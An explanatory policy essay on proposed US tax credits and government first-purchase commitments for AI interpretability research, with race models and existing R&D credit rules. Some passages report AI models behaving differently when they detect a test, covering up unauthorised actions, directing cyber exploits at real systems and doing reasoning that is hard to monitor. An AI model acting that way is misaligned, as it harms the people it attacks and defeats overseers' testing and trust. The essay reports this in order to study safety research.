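# Tax Credits and Government First Purchases as Incentives for AI Interpretability Work

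## What is being proposed?

Since 2025, several American policy writers have proposed that the federal government use the tax system and its own purchasing to pay companies to do more interpretability research or to use its results. Interpretability research examines an AI system's internal workings to explain, in terms people can understand, why it behaves as it does. The field exists because engineers train modern AI models instead of writing them line by line. In training, a computer adjusts a very large set of numbers, called a neural network, until the outputs come out right. Engineers can read every one of those numbers without knowing what they do together.

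One example of an interpretability finding comes from 2025, when Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, traced how one of those models adds 36 and 59. One group of internal components estimated the rough size of the answer while another computed the last digit, and together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, which was not the method they had traced.

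That reply was an explanation generated after the fact. Other tools of this kind vary a model's input, track the output, and report which words in, for example, a loan application seemed to matter most. Such explanations can be useful, but they can also be plausible and wrong, and only examining the model's internals shows whether they are right. Interpretability also differs from building a model to be simple from the start. Anyone can follow each step of a points-based credit score, so there is nothing to uncover, but nobody has built a leading language model that way. These distinctions matter for public spending because a law that subsidised "explainable AI" without defining it could pay for a feature that displays doubtful reasons. *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025), in which the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a 25 percent research credit, puts "interpretability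 and explainability measures" under a single heading.

### Who gets the money, and when

A research credit would go to developers, the companies that train AI models. A developer would subtract a percentage of its yearly spending on interpretability staff and computing from its tax bill when it filed its return. It would receive the credit after spending the money, whether or not the research produced any findings.

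A credit for adopters would go to deployers, the companies that use a developer's model in their own products or work. For example, a bank that chose a more interpretable model to screen loan applications would claim the credit after buying the service. The developer would receive nothing from the Treasury and would gain only if the credit brought in customers who would otherwise have chosen a rival's less interpretable model. Any effect on research would therefore depend on how much the developer expects the credit to increase its sales.

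Under the purchasing proposal, a federal agency would act as a buyer of first resort, committing to buy a new kind of product before an ordinary market for it exists. The seller is paid on delivery, which may come years after the commitment. The strictest version is an advance market commitment, in which the government binds itself to buy a set amount at a set price if the product meets a specification. The proposal concerns "interpretability platforms", meaning tools for looking inside models, so the seller could be a specialist firm that doesn't train large models.

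### Credits, deductions and windfalls

Suppose a developer spends $10 million in a year on interpretability research. A deduction takes that $10 million off the company's taxable income, which saves $2.1 million at the federal corporate tax rate of 21 percent. American companies already have this benefit, because the budget law of July 2025 let them deduct domestic research costs in full again, as APS News reported in *Congress passes reconciliation bill, with impacts for R&D* (2025). A credit is subtracted from the tax itself, so a 25 percent credit would save the company $2.5 million on top of the deduction, though tax law often reduces one when a company claims the other.

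Now suppose the developer is barely profitable and owes only $1 million in tax. An ordinary credit eliminates that tax and leaves $1.5 million unused, which the company can at best carry forward to a later year. If the credit is refundable, the Treasury pays the remaining $1.5 million in cash. A start-up that expects years of losses will care much more about refundability than about the headline rate.

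If the developer would have spent $8 million without any credit, the government got $2 million of extra research for its $2.5 million. Economists call research that happens only because of the incentive "additionality". The credit on the other $8 million, which comes to $2 million, is a windfall, because the company would have done that research anyway.

The usual fix is an incremental credit, which covers only spending above a base amount. With a base of $8 million, a developer that spends $10 million collects 25 percent of the $2 million difference, or $500,000. It still receives 25 cents for each extra dollar of research, but the public cost is four fifths lower than with a credit on all spending. However, nobody can observe what the company would have spent without the credit. If it had planned to go from $8 million to $10 million anyway, the entire $500,000 is a windfall, which is plausible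 in an industry where research budgets have been growing quickly.

### The memo that names all three

All three incentives appear in a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, written while the White House was preparing a 2025 update of its National AI R&D Strategic Plan. The memo's case starts with the adoption of AI. The National Security Commission on AI, a bipartisan federal body, warned in 2021 that leaders would not adopt AI systems that behave unpredictably and that Congress would not fund them. If so, opacity holds back American use of AI where the government most wants it, such as in defence and intelligence.

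The memo also makes an argument from timing. It cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that reliable understanding of model internals could take five to ten years, and forecasts that human-level general-purpose AI could arrive as early as 2027. On those timelines, the government would have to choose between deploying powerful systems that nobody understands and holding back while others deploy them. Both timelines are forecasts, and the government may not face this choice if either is wrong.

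The memo then gives three practical uses:

- Models keep reasoning from outdated facts. Researchers can edit individual facts inside a model, but the edits tend to damage its performance elsewhere, and a better map of how the model stores knowledge might allow cleaner edits.
- Models memorise secrets from their training data, which attackers can extract. Methods for making a model forget such material have the same side effects, and might improve in the same way.
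- Users can "jailbreak" models, that is, word a request so that the model's safeguards fail. Developers now discover these weaknesses by trial and error, and interpretability might let them locate the dangerous knowledge directly.

The Federation acknowledges that all of these are only possibilities. It notes that the field has attracted sceptics, and that a sound safety strategy also needs testing of models' behaviour and measures to control them. So the memo argues that interpretability research is worth pursuing because it might bring large benefits, a weaker claim than that interpretability already makes AI reliable enough for a battlefield.

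Its first recommendation is that the federal government name interpretability a "strategic priority" in the national research plan. The White House budget office would then tell agencies to align their budget requests with the plan, Congress would appropriate money, and agencies such as the National Science Foundation and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would launch programmes. The second recommendation is for research agreements under which agencies, AI companies and interpretability groups would "red team" high-stakes systems (attack them to find weaknesses) and then use interpretability to fix what they found. The third is that agencies buying advanced AI for high-stakes work should prefer more interpretable systems.

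The two tax credits and the buyer-of-first-resort idea are in the first recommendation, in a list that also includes prizes, fast grants and advance market commitments. Each gets about a sentence, with no rate for either credit, no cost estimate and no definition of qualifying research spending. The suggested route also doesn't suit the tax credits very well. A science agency with a larger appropriation can fund grants and prizes, and perhaps purchases, but it cannot create a tax credit. Congress has to write that into the tax code, through different committees, and a line in a research plan does little to make that happen.

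The Federation itself raises a harder problem. Rewarding interpretable AI requires a way to tell which systems are interpretable, or at least which companies are making a serious effort, and no ranking of either kind exists. The Federation suggests that companies could disclose how they use interpretability to test models before release, but doubts that this would be enough. It also suggests that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency, could start work on standard metrics, though it concedes this may be premature.

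The gap weakens the three incentives to different degrees. A research credit pays for inputs, so the tax authority needs receipts and a workable definition of interpretability research, which is itself difficult to write. A credit for adopters depends on a property of the product, and without a measure of that property, neither the bank nor the tax authority can tell whether a purchase qualifies. Government purchasing falls in between, because an agency can write a specification for one tool and one task without ranking the whole industry.

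### Why pay companies instead of ordering them?

Yonathan Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, makes the fullest political case for incentives in the essay *Catalytic Regulation* (April 2026). Arbel notes that policymakers saw AI as a race with China, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for removing barriers to innovation, and industry lobbyists fought even light rules. Arbel argues that tax credits and procurement incentives avoid this opposition because they "neither impose compliance costs nor slow development", and no senator has to argue for restricting an American company. Axios had similarly reported in March 2025 that there was "virtually no appetite among Republicans" for new regulation of the AI industry.

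Arbel also argues that, whoever controls Congress, nobody yet knows what a good safety mandate would require. Many safety benchmarks mostly track how capable a model is, so a company can look safer by building a more capable model. Incentives could pay for the needed research now, and a later legislature could turn the findings into rules. Courts might use them sooner, since established good practice helps define "reasonable care" in negligence law.

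The credits would involve some compliance costs, because Arbel wants audits to check that companies spend a safety research credit on safety, and certification for any AI product whose buyers would receive a credit. A company can avoid these costs by not claiming, but that also means a developer with little interest in safety can ignore the scheme. Arbel accepts that incentives alone may not bring every company up to a high standard, and the framework in Eyal and Arbel (2025), *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, combines credits with escalating tax penalties for non-compliance.

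The description of the political mood quickly became outdated, and it only ever applied to Washington. Some states had already taken a different approach. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 1, 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *The Paypers* in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). In July 2026, three months after Arbel's essay, Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

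Some of the companies concerned have also moved toward supporting regulation. *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (Newsweek, 2026) reports that Amodei wants American firms to "pace the frontier in democracies with strong regulation". In the November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei asked for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had backed Amodei's September call for a slowdown. The companies have a stake in the rules, and Representative Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, replied that technology executives end up writing the laws that regulate them. Still, as of December 2026, the industry is no longer united against a mandate.

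Congress has also considered rules for advanced AI but has not enacted a statute. In July 2026 two Republican representatives, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, introduced the FRONTIER Act with Democratic support. According to the sponsors' summary, reported in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk. In September senators were debating a "duty of care" that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Two weeks later the bipartisan Senate talks had stalled, as Everett and Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). Democrats won both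 chambers in the November elections and take control in January 2027.

The argument that Congress will pass only incentives is much weaker than it was in April. The argument that too little is known to mandate interpretability has held up better. The duties listed in the FRONTIER Act summary are audits, frameworks and reports, and a company could meet all of them without understanding its model's internals any better than before. A mandate to be interpretable would face the same problem as a tax credit for adopters, because there is no standard way to measure interpretability.

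### How far the idea has got in law

The tax credit proposed by Americans for Responsible Innovation has not got far. The group lobbied Republicans in March 2025 to include it in that year's budget package, but the law President Trump signed on July 4 restored the deduction for all domestic research, with no special treatment for safety work. By September 2026, the group had signed a joint letter to Senate leaders. The signers' central request was for "mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards", and their minimum demands did not include a tax credit (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026).

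The American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker*, a running list of federal AI bills, included no tax credit for AI safety or interpretability research as of July 2026. The tracker may have missed a bill, and someone may have introduced one since, but the autumn's reporting on Congress is about audits, duties of care and pauses. The AI-related credits on the list subsidise training for workers. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Workforce Training Act* (2026) would give employers 30 percent of what they spend on AI courses, up to $2,500 per employee a year, and the American Leadership in AI Act would give companies 50 percent for cybersecurity training. The closest proposal to an incentive for interpretability is the AI Grand Challenges Act, which would let the National Science Foundation offer prizes of at least $1 million for work on subjects including the safety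 and transparency of AI systems. The TEST AI Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology find out whether it can develop measurement standards for the AI systems that federal agencies use. This is relevant to the missing ranking, though the bill offers companies no money.

The executive branch has gone further than Congress. The AI Action Plan, which Arbel cites as evidence of a deregulatory mood, recommends that DARPA lead a programme on interpretability and that the next national research plan include the subject. These proposals cover most of the Federation's first recommendation, but not the tax credits.

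A new research credit for AI companies would need sponsors in a Congress where some members propose to raise taxes on those companies. *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, proposes to limit bonus depreciation, which lets a company deduct the cost of equipment at once instead of over many years. One of Warner's bills would deny it to AI data centres that lack a high environmental rating. Another would deny it to all AI data centres for five years and spend the proceeds on displaced workers. The same package would forbid federal agencies to buy AI models that have not passed tests for generating sexual abuse imagery. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a draft on Senator Bernie Sanders's website, would put an excise tax on "systemically important AI activity".

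## Do companies do too little interpretability research?

Paying companies to do more interpretability research makes sense only if they would otherwise do too little. To an economist, companies do too little when they skip research that would be worth more to society than it costs, because they would collect only part of the benefit. The Federation of American Scientists makes a version of this argument. It wants interpretability named a strategic priority because that label is meant for research that industry is likely to neglect for lack of immediate commercial returns.

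### What a company gives away and what it keeps

Published findings help rivals who paid nothing for them. In 2026 Anthropic published the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a method for reading out the concepts that a model represents partway through its calculations, and any competitor can now use it. Publishing can also benefit the publisher when others build on the work. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved J-lens that borrows from the R-lens, a variant posted on the online forum LessWrong, and they released their own code too.

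Companies also keep some of what they learn. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei says Anthropic will try to use interpretability commercially to gain a "unique advantage", and tells competitors who dislike the idea to invest more themselves. This can work only if rivals can't immediately copy everything. Publishing good research also helps a company hire, and the essay advertises jobs on Anthropic's interpretability team. In any case, nearly all research spills over to rivals, which justifies a general research credit but doesn't show that interpretability deserves a better rate than other fields, such as battery chemistry.

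The argument for special treatment depends more on harm to outsiders. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. The victims of such incidents may have no contract with the developer and no influence over its research budget.

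Developers bear some of this harm themselves through lawsuits, lost customers and staff time, which can be enough to make them act. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* (November 2026), OpenAI staff spent the summer trying to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. Its leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke several times with Goodfire, a start-up that specialises in interpretability, and OpenAI explored buying it for more than $5 billion. OpenAI had a strong private reason to want interpretability, but the talks took place after the breaches. The private incentive is also weakest for the worst accidents. A company can lose no more than everything it has, so a disaster ten times larger than one that would bankrupt it would cost it the same.

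Developers also need interpretability to test their own products. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes how Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour its developers did not intend. The model appeared perfectly aligned because it had detected that it was in a test. Researchers measured the difference between the model's internal activity on prompts such as "you're in a test" and on prompts about talking to a real user, then subtracted that difference while the model ran. The model stopped behaving as if it were in a test, which made the results informative again. A company that wants to know what it is about to release therefore has a strong reason to pay for this kind of work.

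Some customers want explanations too. Amodei notes that the law requires lenders to be able to explain mortgage decisions, so they can't use opaque models to make them. When Goodfire announced a collaboration with the Mayo Clinic, its chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, said that many clinical uses of AI "remain blocked" because the models are disconnected from real-world understanding. Goodfire sells a remedy for this problem, so it has an interest in saying this, but the Mayo Clinic did agree to work with it.

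### What racing does to safety spending

Competition could still push spending below what the companies themselves would like. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) calls competitive underinvestment in safety a familiar mechanism in economic models, and there is some behavioural evidence for it. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe development and a faster, unsafe kind. Those who were behind chose the unsafe kind more often, and participants also responded to their opponent's last move. The participants were playing a game, not running AI companies, but the result makes it less likely that unsafe choices come from an appetite for risk alone.

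Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model a race in which each firm buys computing power, or "compute", and divides it between performance and safety. Two equations describe what the firm gets for its money:

- performance = B × (performance compute)^β
- safety = A × (safety compute)^α × performance^(−θ)

A and B measure how productive the firm is, and the exponents α and β give the returns to extra compute in each activity. The key number is θ (theta), which measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance rises. "Safety" means the odds that the firm does not cause a disaster, so a safety of 4 means odds of four to one, or an 80 percent chance of no disaster.

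A firm's chance of winning equals its share of the firms' total performance. The winner collects a prize only if no disaster occurs, and every firm suffers a loss if one does. Each firm chooses the two amounts of compute that are best for it, given what the others choose.

Now suppose compute gets cheaper for everyone. If a firm doubles both kinds of compute, its safety changes by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). In the paper's main illustration, α and β are both 0.5. With θ at 0.5, safety then rises by about 19 percent. With θ at 1.5, it falls by about 16 percent, because the more powerful system creates more danger than the extra safety work removes. When firms are identical, cheaper compute therefore raises safety if θ is below α/β and lowers it if θ is above that ratio.

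Nobody has measured θ for interpretability, and there is evidence for both a high and a low value. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. If stronger models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, understanding them takes more work, and θ is high. But Nanda points out that researchers could study a model's awareness of being tested only once models were capable enough to have it. Better models also help with the research itself, which lowers θ.

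A tax credit for interpretability would make only safety compute cheaper. Jensen and colleagues don't solve that case, but their equations can be solved for it if safety compute is given its own price. For identical firms with the same exponents of 0.5, cheaper safety compute raises safety at any positive value of θ. A firm collects the prize only if there is no disaster, so a safer race is more worth winning, and each firm also buys more performance compute, which offsets some of the gain in safety.

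This result is fairly encouraging for a targeted credit, as long as the tax authority can distinguish the two kinds of spending. If firms can claim performance work as safety work, the credit becomes a general subsidy again, and its effect depends on θ. In a summary of the paper, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen reaches a similar view by a different argument. Jensen finds simple price changes unpromising and thinks subsidies tied to what a firm does, such as a discount for passing a safety audit, would be "probably much better".

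The model's results are less encouraging for subsidising one firm but not its rivals. A large enough subsidy makes disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because the rivals can no longer compete and the favoured firm is free to be careful. A modest subsidy can make disaster more likely by pushing the rivals to cut corners to keep up. Favouring the more safety-conscious firm reliably helps only if its rivals think safety is nearly free and if only the eventual winner can cause a disaster. These results concern compute that the firm can use for anything, so they apply to an interpretability credit only to the extent that the firm can use the money for other things. They still matter for the credit's design, because a non-refundable credit would favour profitable developers over loss-making ones.

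*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a working paper from the University of Chicago and Vanderbilt, instead assumes that firms have a limited stock of resources to divide between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Safety lowers the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe, but delays its arrival. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

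The paper also finds that reaching AGI has a positive expected value for the firms only if there are fewer than a critical number of them. Above that number, the expected value is negative even for the firms themselves, but they race anyway. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had stayed in the race, so it may as well try to win.

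Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It can also make AGI safer if there are fewer firms than the critical number, because the firms spend part of the extra resources on safety. Above that number, it makes AGI more dangerous.

Windfalls therefore matter more in the Chicago model than in the model by Jensen and colleagues. In the Jensen model, firms can buy as much compute as they want at the going price, so paying them for safety work they had already planned doesn't change what they do. In the Chicago model, resources are scarce, so the same payment frees money for speed. In a crowded race, a credit on all interpretability spending could do some harm through its windfall, even while its lower price encourages more interpretability work. An incremental credit would reduce this risk. This is an inference from the model's structure, because the Chicago paper's abstract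 doesn't list safety-only subsidies among the policies it examines. The abstract also doesn't give a critical number to compare with today's handful of leading developers.

The results also depend on how a model sets up the race. An earlier paper, *Competitively Irresponsible* (Polborn, 2025), found that the danger comes from having at least two competitors and that each competitor beyond the second makes the race less reckless, which is the opposite of the later paper's result. In both models, a lone firm would be more careful than a pair.

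Even a very effective subsidy might not stop firms from racing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop while safety knowledge advances at its own pace, with a risk of disaster whenever capability is ahead of safety. In the version where that risk rises in proportion to the gap, both firms could still race at full speed even if safety advanced almost as fast as they can develop. More interpretability research would be worthwhile because it would narrow the gap, but the firms would still have a reason to race unless some constraint bound all of them.

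That may be why some executives ask for regulation. UChicago News quotes Bueno de Mesquita as suggesting that firms may support common rules because the rules relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. A tax credit does not relieve that pressure, since a rival can decline to claim it.

### How much of this research is there?

The models can show why companies might spend too little on interpretability, but finding out whether they do would require knowing what they spend. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI do not appear to publish budgets or headcounts for this work. Anthropic's research page lists 35 posts by its interpretability team, against 50 on alignment, but doesn't give the team's size. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's clearest recent statement of its plans, has eight authors, which is only a rough hint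 at the size of the team. There is no similar hint for OpenAI. Amodei wrote in 2025 that Anthropic's rivals Google DeepMind and OpenAI had "some interpretability efforts" and should give them more resources.

Estimates of the field's size are rough. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers were working on "pragmatic" interpretability, one branch of the field. The podcast host Robert Wiblin said in his introduction to a 2025 interview with Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, that the field had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. The two figures are compatible because the larger one covers more kinds of work and probably includes part-time researchers and students.

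Private investment in specialist firms is easier to see. Goodfire's *Announcing our $50M Series A* reported a first large funding round in April 2025. Goodfire raised another $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to *Goodfire vs OpenAI*, a page on a company-comparison website. The price OpenAI considered later that year was at least four times that valuation. Investors were clearly willing to fund interpretability, but Goodfire will spend some of this capital on sales and on products for biology.

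There appears to be no published total for US government spending on interpretability either. One public project is the National Deep Inference Fabric, a computing service that lets outside researchers study the internals of large models. In *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security*, Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025) asked for sustained federal funding for the project but named no amount.

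The claim that companies underinvest in interpretability research is inferred from their incentives, without spending data to support it. Without a record of past spending, Congress also cannot estimate what a tax credit would cost, and the tax authority cannot set a sensible base amount for an incremental credit.

### Money, people, computers or access?

A subsidy helps most where money is scarce, and the leading developers probably have enough. A company that can consider a $5 billion acquisition can afford more interpretability researchers if it wants them. A tax credit might still change how managers divide the budget by making interpretability look cheaper relative to the alternatives.

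Skilled people are harder to find. Amodei wrote in 2025 that the field needed many more independent and academic researchers, and suggested recruiting neuroscientists. If the supply of trained people grows slowly, part of a tax credit will at first go to higher pay for researchers already in the field.

Computing power matters less, at least for some of the work. Amodei says many parts of interpretability don't require huge computing resources, which is one reason it suits universities. Bau and colleagues see a greater need, and ask federal agencies to build and set aside computers for interpretability. The two views are compatible, since a small experiment on a small model needs little computing power but running a frontier model while recording its internals needs a lot.

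The tightest limit on outside researchers in 2025 was access to models' internals, since most American developers let outsiders see only what their models write. Bau and colleagues complained that researchers studying "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had to concentrate on the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 because OpenAI offered no way to inspect its own. The National Deep Inference Fabric is designed to get around this by letting researchers send analysis code to a secure system that holds the model and get results back without being able to copy the model. Bau directs the project and McGrath co-founded Goodfire, so both had something to gain from the recommendations, but the problem they describe is real and persists. A project in Anthropic's own fellowship programme produced the improved J-lens in 2026, and the tool's public demonstration runs on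 Qwen, a Chinese model whose internals anyone can download.

A research tax credit for developers would not give outside researchers more access to models. It would pay the companies that can already examine the internals of their models and leave out universities and non-profits, which generally owe no corporate income tax. To relieve this shortage, a subsidy would have to reward developers for giving outsiders access.

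AI agents, which can carry out long tasks on their own, are changing which of these shortages matters. Developers already use AI systems to label the millions of concepts that researchers find inside models. Goodfire's tool Silico takes a research goal, plans experiments, runs them across many computers and returns results that a person can inspect, according to AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools*. If tools like this work well, a company can fund more research without hiring anyone, so more of a tax credit would go to research and less to higher pay for researchers. But demand for computing power would rise, and interpretability agents would compete for chips with the agents that make models more capable, which is the trade-off in both race models.

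People would still have to check the agents' results. Nanda warns that researchers in this field fool themselves very easily, and a tool that quickly produces plausible findings gives them more chances to do so. The agents also speed up capability research, so interpretability could remain as far behind as before.

### Is more of it worth buying?

All of this assumes that the research is valuable, which some experts doubt. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, whom the Federation of American Scientists cites as sceptics, argued in 2025 that neural networks are complex systems that nobody can reduce to mechanisms simple enough for a person to follow. If they are right, a subsidy for taking models apart piece by piece would fund work that cannot succeed.

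More damaging evidence came from Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, which spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. A single component of a neural network usually responds to many unrelated things, so this technique looks for combinations of components that each correspond to one concept. Anthropic had used it to find more than 30 million concepts in one of its models. But nobody knew whether this was useful, so the DeepMind team began comparing the technique with simpler ones on practical tasks. It did well when researchers wanted hypotheses about a model whose workings they didn't understand, but much cruder methods beat it when they already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

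In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues announced that their team had moved from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to "pragmatic interpretability", meaning work on concrete safety problems with progress checked against measurable tasks. Nanda's favourite example is the Claude Sonnet test described above, in which a simple subtraction was enough and years of work towards fully understanding models contributed nothing. In Wiblin's summary, Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

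Critics of the change disagree about what is wrong with it. In a comment under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader argued that almost nobody can say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will prove useful, and that Newton and Darwin could not have done so either. This is a fair objection to judging basic science by its immediate uses, but a weak reason to fund any particular project, because it applies equally to research that leads nowhere. Yogesh objects to the halfway position in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 blog post. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into words can describe thoughts the model never had, so on this view researchers should either really understand the model or openly settle for improving a measured result.

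Evidence from 2026 supports the pragmatists. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's team, which had long aimed to understand models fully, has also shifted substantially towards work likely to help with safety now or within 6 to 18 months. The team uses interpretability to investigate why models misbehaved in real incidents, and is developing ways to monitor models' internal activity for bad intentions they don't write down. The basic methods are improving too. Ayonrinde and Lindsey found that their version of the J-lens identified the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions, though they describe the result as preliminary.

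This complicates the case for a subsidy. The interpretability work that has proved useful helps companies test products and explain accidents, so they now have strong reasons to fund it themselves. They are most likely to neglect the long-term attempt to understand models completely, and two of the leading teams have just moved away from it. They may have done so because the payoff is too distant for a private company, which is a classic reason for public funding. But if they left because the approach doesn't work, public money would revive a project that its own specialists had good reason to drop. Nanda's account supports the second explanation for sparse autoencoders, but it is much weaker evidence about untried methods. A credit on all interpretability spending would not distinguish between these cases, and most of the money would go to work that companies already want to do.

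## What do existing tax credits already pay an AI company?

American companies can probably already claim a tax credit for most of their interpretability research. Congress created a general research credit in 1981, now in section 41 of the tax code, and made it permanent in 2015. *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit* (2026), a Congressional Research Service review, reports that Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation expects the credit to cost $188.9 billion over fiscal years 2025 to 2029. A new credit for interpretability would add to this one or replace part of it, so its effect would depend on what developers get now.

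### Does interpretability research qualify?

Research has to pass four tests to earn the credit:

- The costs must come from work that is experimental "in the laboratory sense" and aims at a new or improved product or process.
- The work must seek information that is technological in nature, which means that it rests on engineering, computer science, or the physical or biological sciences.
- The findings must be useful for a new or improved "business component", such as a product, process or piece of software that the company will sell, license or use itself.
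- The company must go through a process of experimentation, comparing alternatives to improve how the component functions or how reliable it is.

Most interpretability work at a developer should qualify for a research tax credit. For example, Anthropic's researchers were doing computer science when they stopped Claude Sonnet 4.5 from recognising that it was being tested. They couldn't know beforehand which intervention would work, and they wanted to find out how a product would behave before releasing it.

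The business component test is the hardest one for interpretability work to meet. A researcher who wants to know how language models represent numbers may have no product in mind. The company can argue that the answer will improve some later model, but the argument gets weaker as the work gets further from anything the company sells.

Some exclusions could also limit what a company can claim. Companies can't claim for research on a product after commercial production begins, so a team investigating why a released model misbehaved would need to connect the work to the next version. Routine quality control doesn't count either. Developing a new way to detect bad intentions inside a model is research, but running the finished detector on every new release probably isn't. Software that a company writes for its own internal use is also excluded, but the statute exempts software for use in qualifying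 research, which should protect most interpretability tools.

Neither the courts nor the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) appears to have ruled on interpretability, so a cautious company might claim less than an aggressive one for the same work.

A developer gets back the same percentage of a researcher's salary whether the researcher works on interpretability or capabilities, so the credit makes research cheaper in general without making interpretability cheaper relative to the alternatives. In the race model by Jensen and colleagues, a general subsidy like this can raise or lower safety. The business component test may even tilt the credit slightly towards capability work, which is easier to connect to a product.

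One little-used part of section 41 does favour basic science. A company that pays a university or non-profit research organisation for basic research with no specific commercial objective can claim 20 percent of its payments above a separate base amount. This credit fits long-term work to understand models completely, but a developer can't claim it for basic research by its own staff.

### Which costs count?

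A company can count the wages of its researchers and their direct supervisors, the supplies they use up, and the computer time it rents for research. It can't count buildings, equipment it owns and writes off over time, general overhead, or benefits such as health insurance. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that these excluded costs make up a quarter to a half of business research spending. Wages were 70 percent of qualifying spending in 2014, the latest year with data.

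A company can usually count 65 percent of what it pays outside contractors for research toward the credit. A developer that paid a specialist such as Goodfire $1 million for interpretability research could normally count $650,000. The share is 75 percent for payments to certain non-profit research consortia. It is 100 percent for payments to universities, federal laboratories and some small firms, but only for energy research.

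Goodfire couldn't claim the credit for the same work if the developer had funded it, because the credit excludes research that someone else pays for. Under Treasury regulations, whether research counts as funded depends on who bears the risk and who keeps the results. A seller can still claim the credit if it gets paid only when the research succeeds and it keeps substantial rights to the findings. The same rule would apply if government became the first buyer of interpretability tools, as proposed. Paying a company for its researchers' time would usually remove its credit, but paying only for a working tool could leave the credit in place.

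For an AI developer, the most important distinction is between renting and owning computers. A developer can count the rent on chips it uses for interpretability experiments, but it generally can't count chips it buys, because they are equipment. Computing that serves paying customers doesn't count in either case. Developers that rent on a large scale for research can therefore claim large credits. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, in the newsletter capefearadvisors, though it could claim only for the share it used for research.

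Meta, which builds its own data centres, may have found a way around the rule by classifying them as "pilot models", meaning experimental versions of a product. This lets Meta treat expensive AI chips as research supplies, according to the New York Times, quoted in *How Meta Uses A.I. Data Centres to Avoid Billions in Federal Taxes* (Heer, 2026). The company's research credits rose from $700 million in 2023 to $2 billion in 2024 and nearly $4 billion in 2025, according to a letter from seven senators described in *An $8 billion Treasury break helped bring Meta’s tax rate to 2%* (Gioino, 2026). If Meta used the simplified credit explained below, the 2025 figure implies about $28 billion of qualifying spending above its base amount.

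Meta says the facilities require real experimentation, while the senators say subsidising the building of a data centre is "not close" to what the credit is for. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), a think tank critical of corporate tax breaks, sides with the senators in *Meta's Outlandish Tax Breaks for AI Data Centers*. If the IRS accepts the claim, the current credit will pay far more for chips than any developer is likely to spend on interpretability staff.

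AI agents make the tax treatment of computing even more important, because a developer whose agents write code and run experiments spends less on wages and more on computing. If a developer replaces $1 million of researchers' wages with $1 million of computing, its qualifying spending stays the same if it rents the computers for research, but most of that $1 million no longer qualifies if the agents run on its own chips. Fees for using another company's AI model are harder to classify, because they pay for both the model and the computer that runs it.

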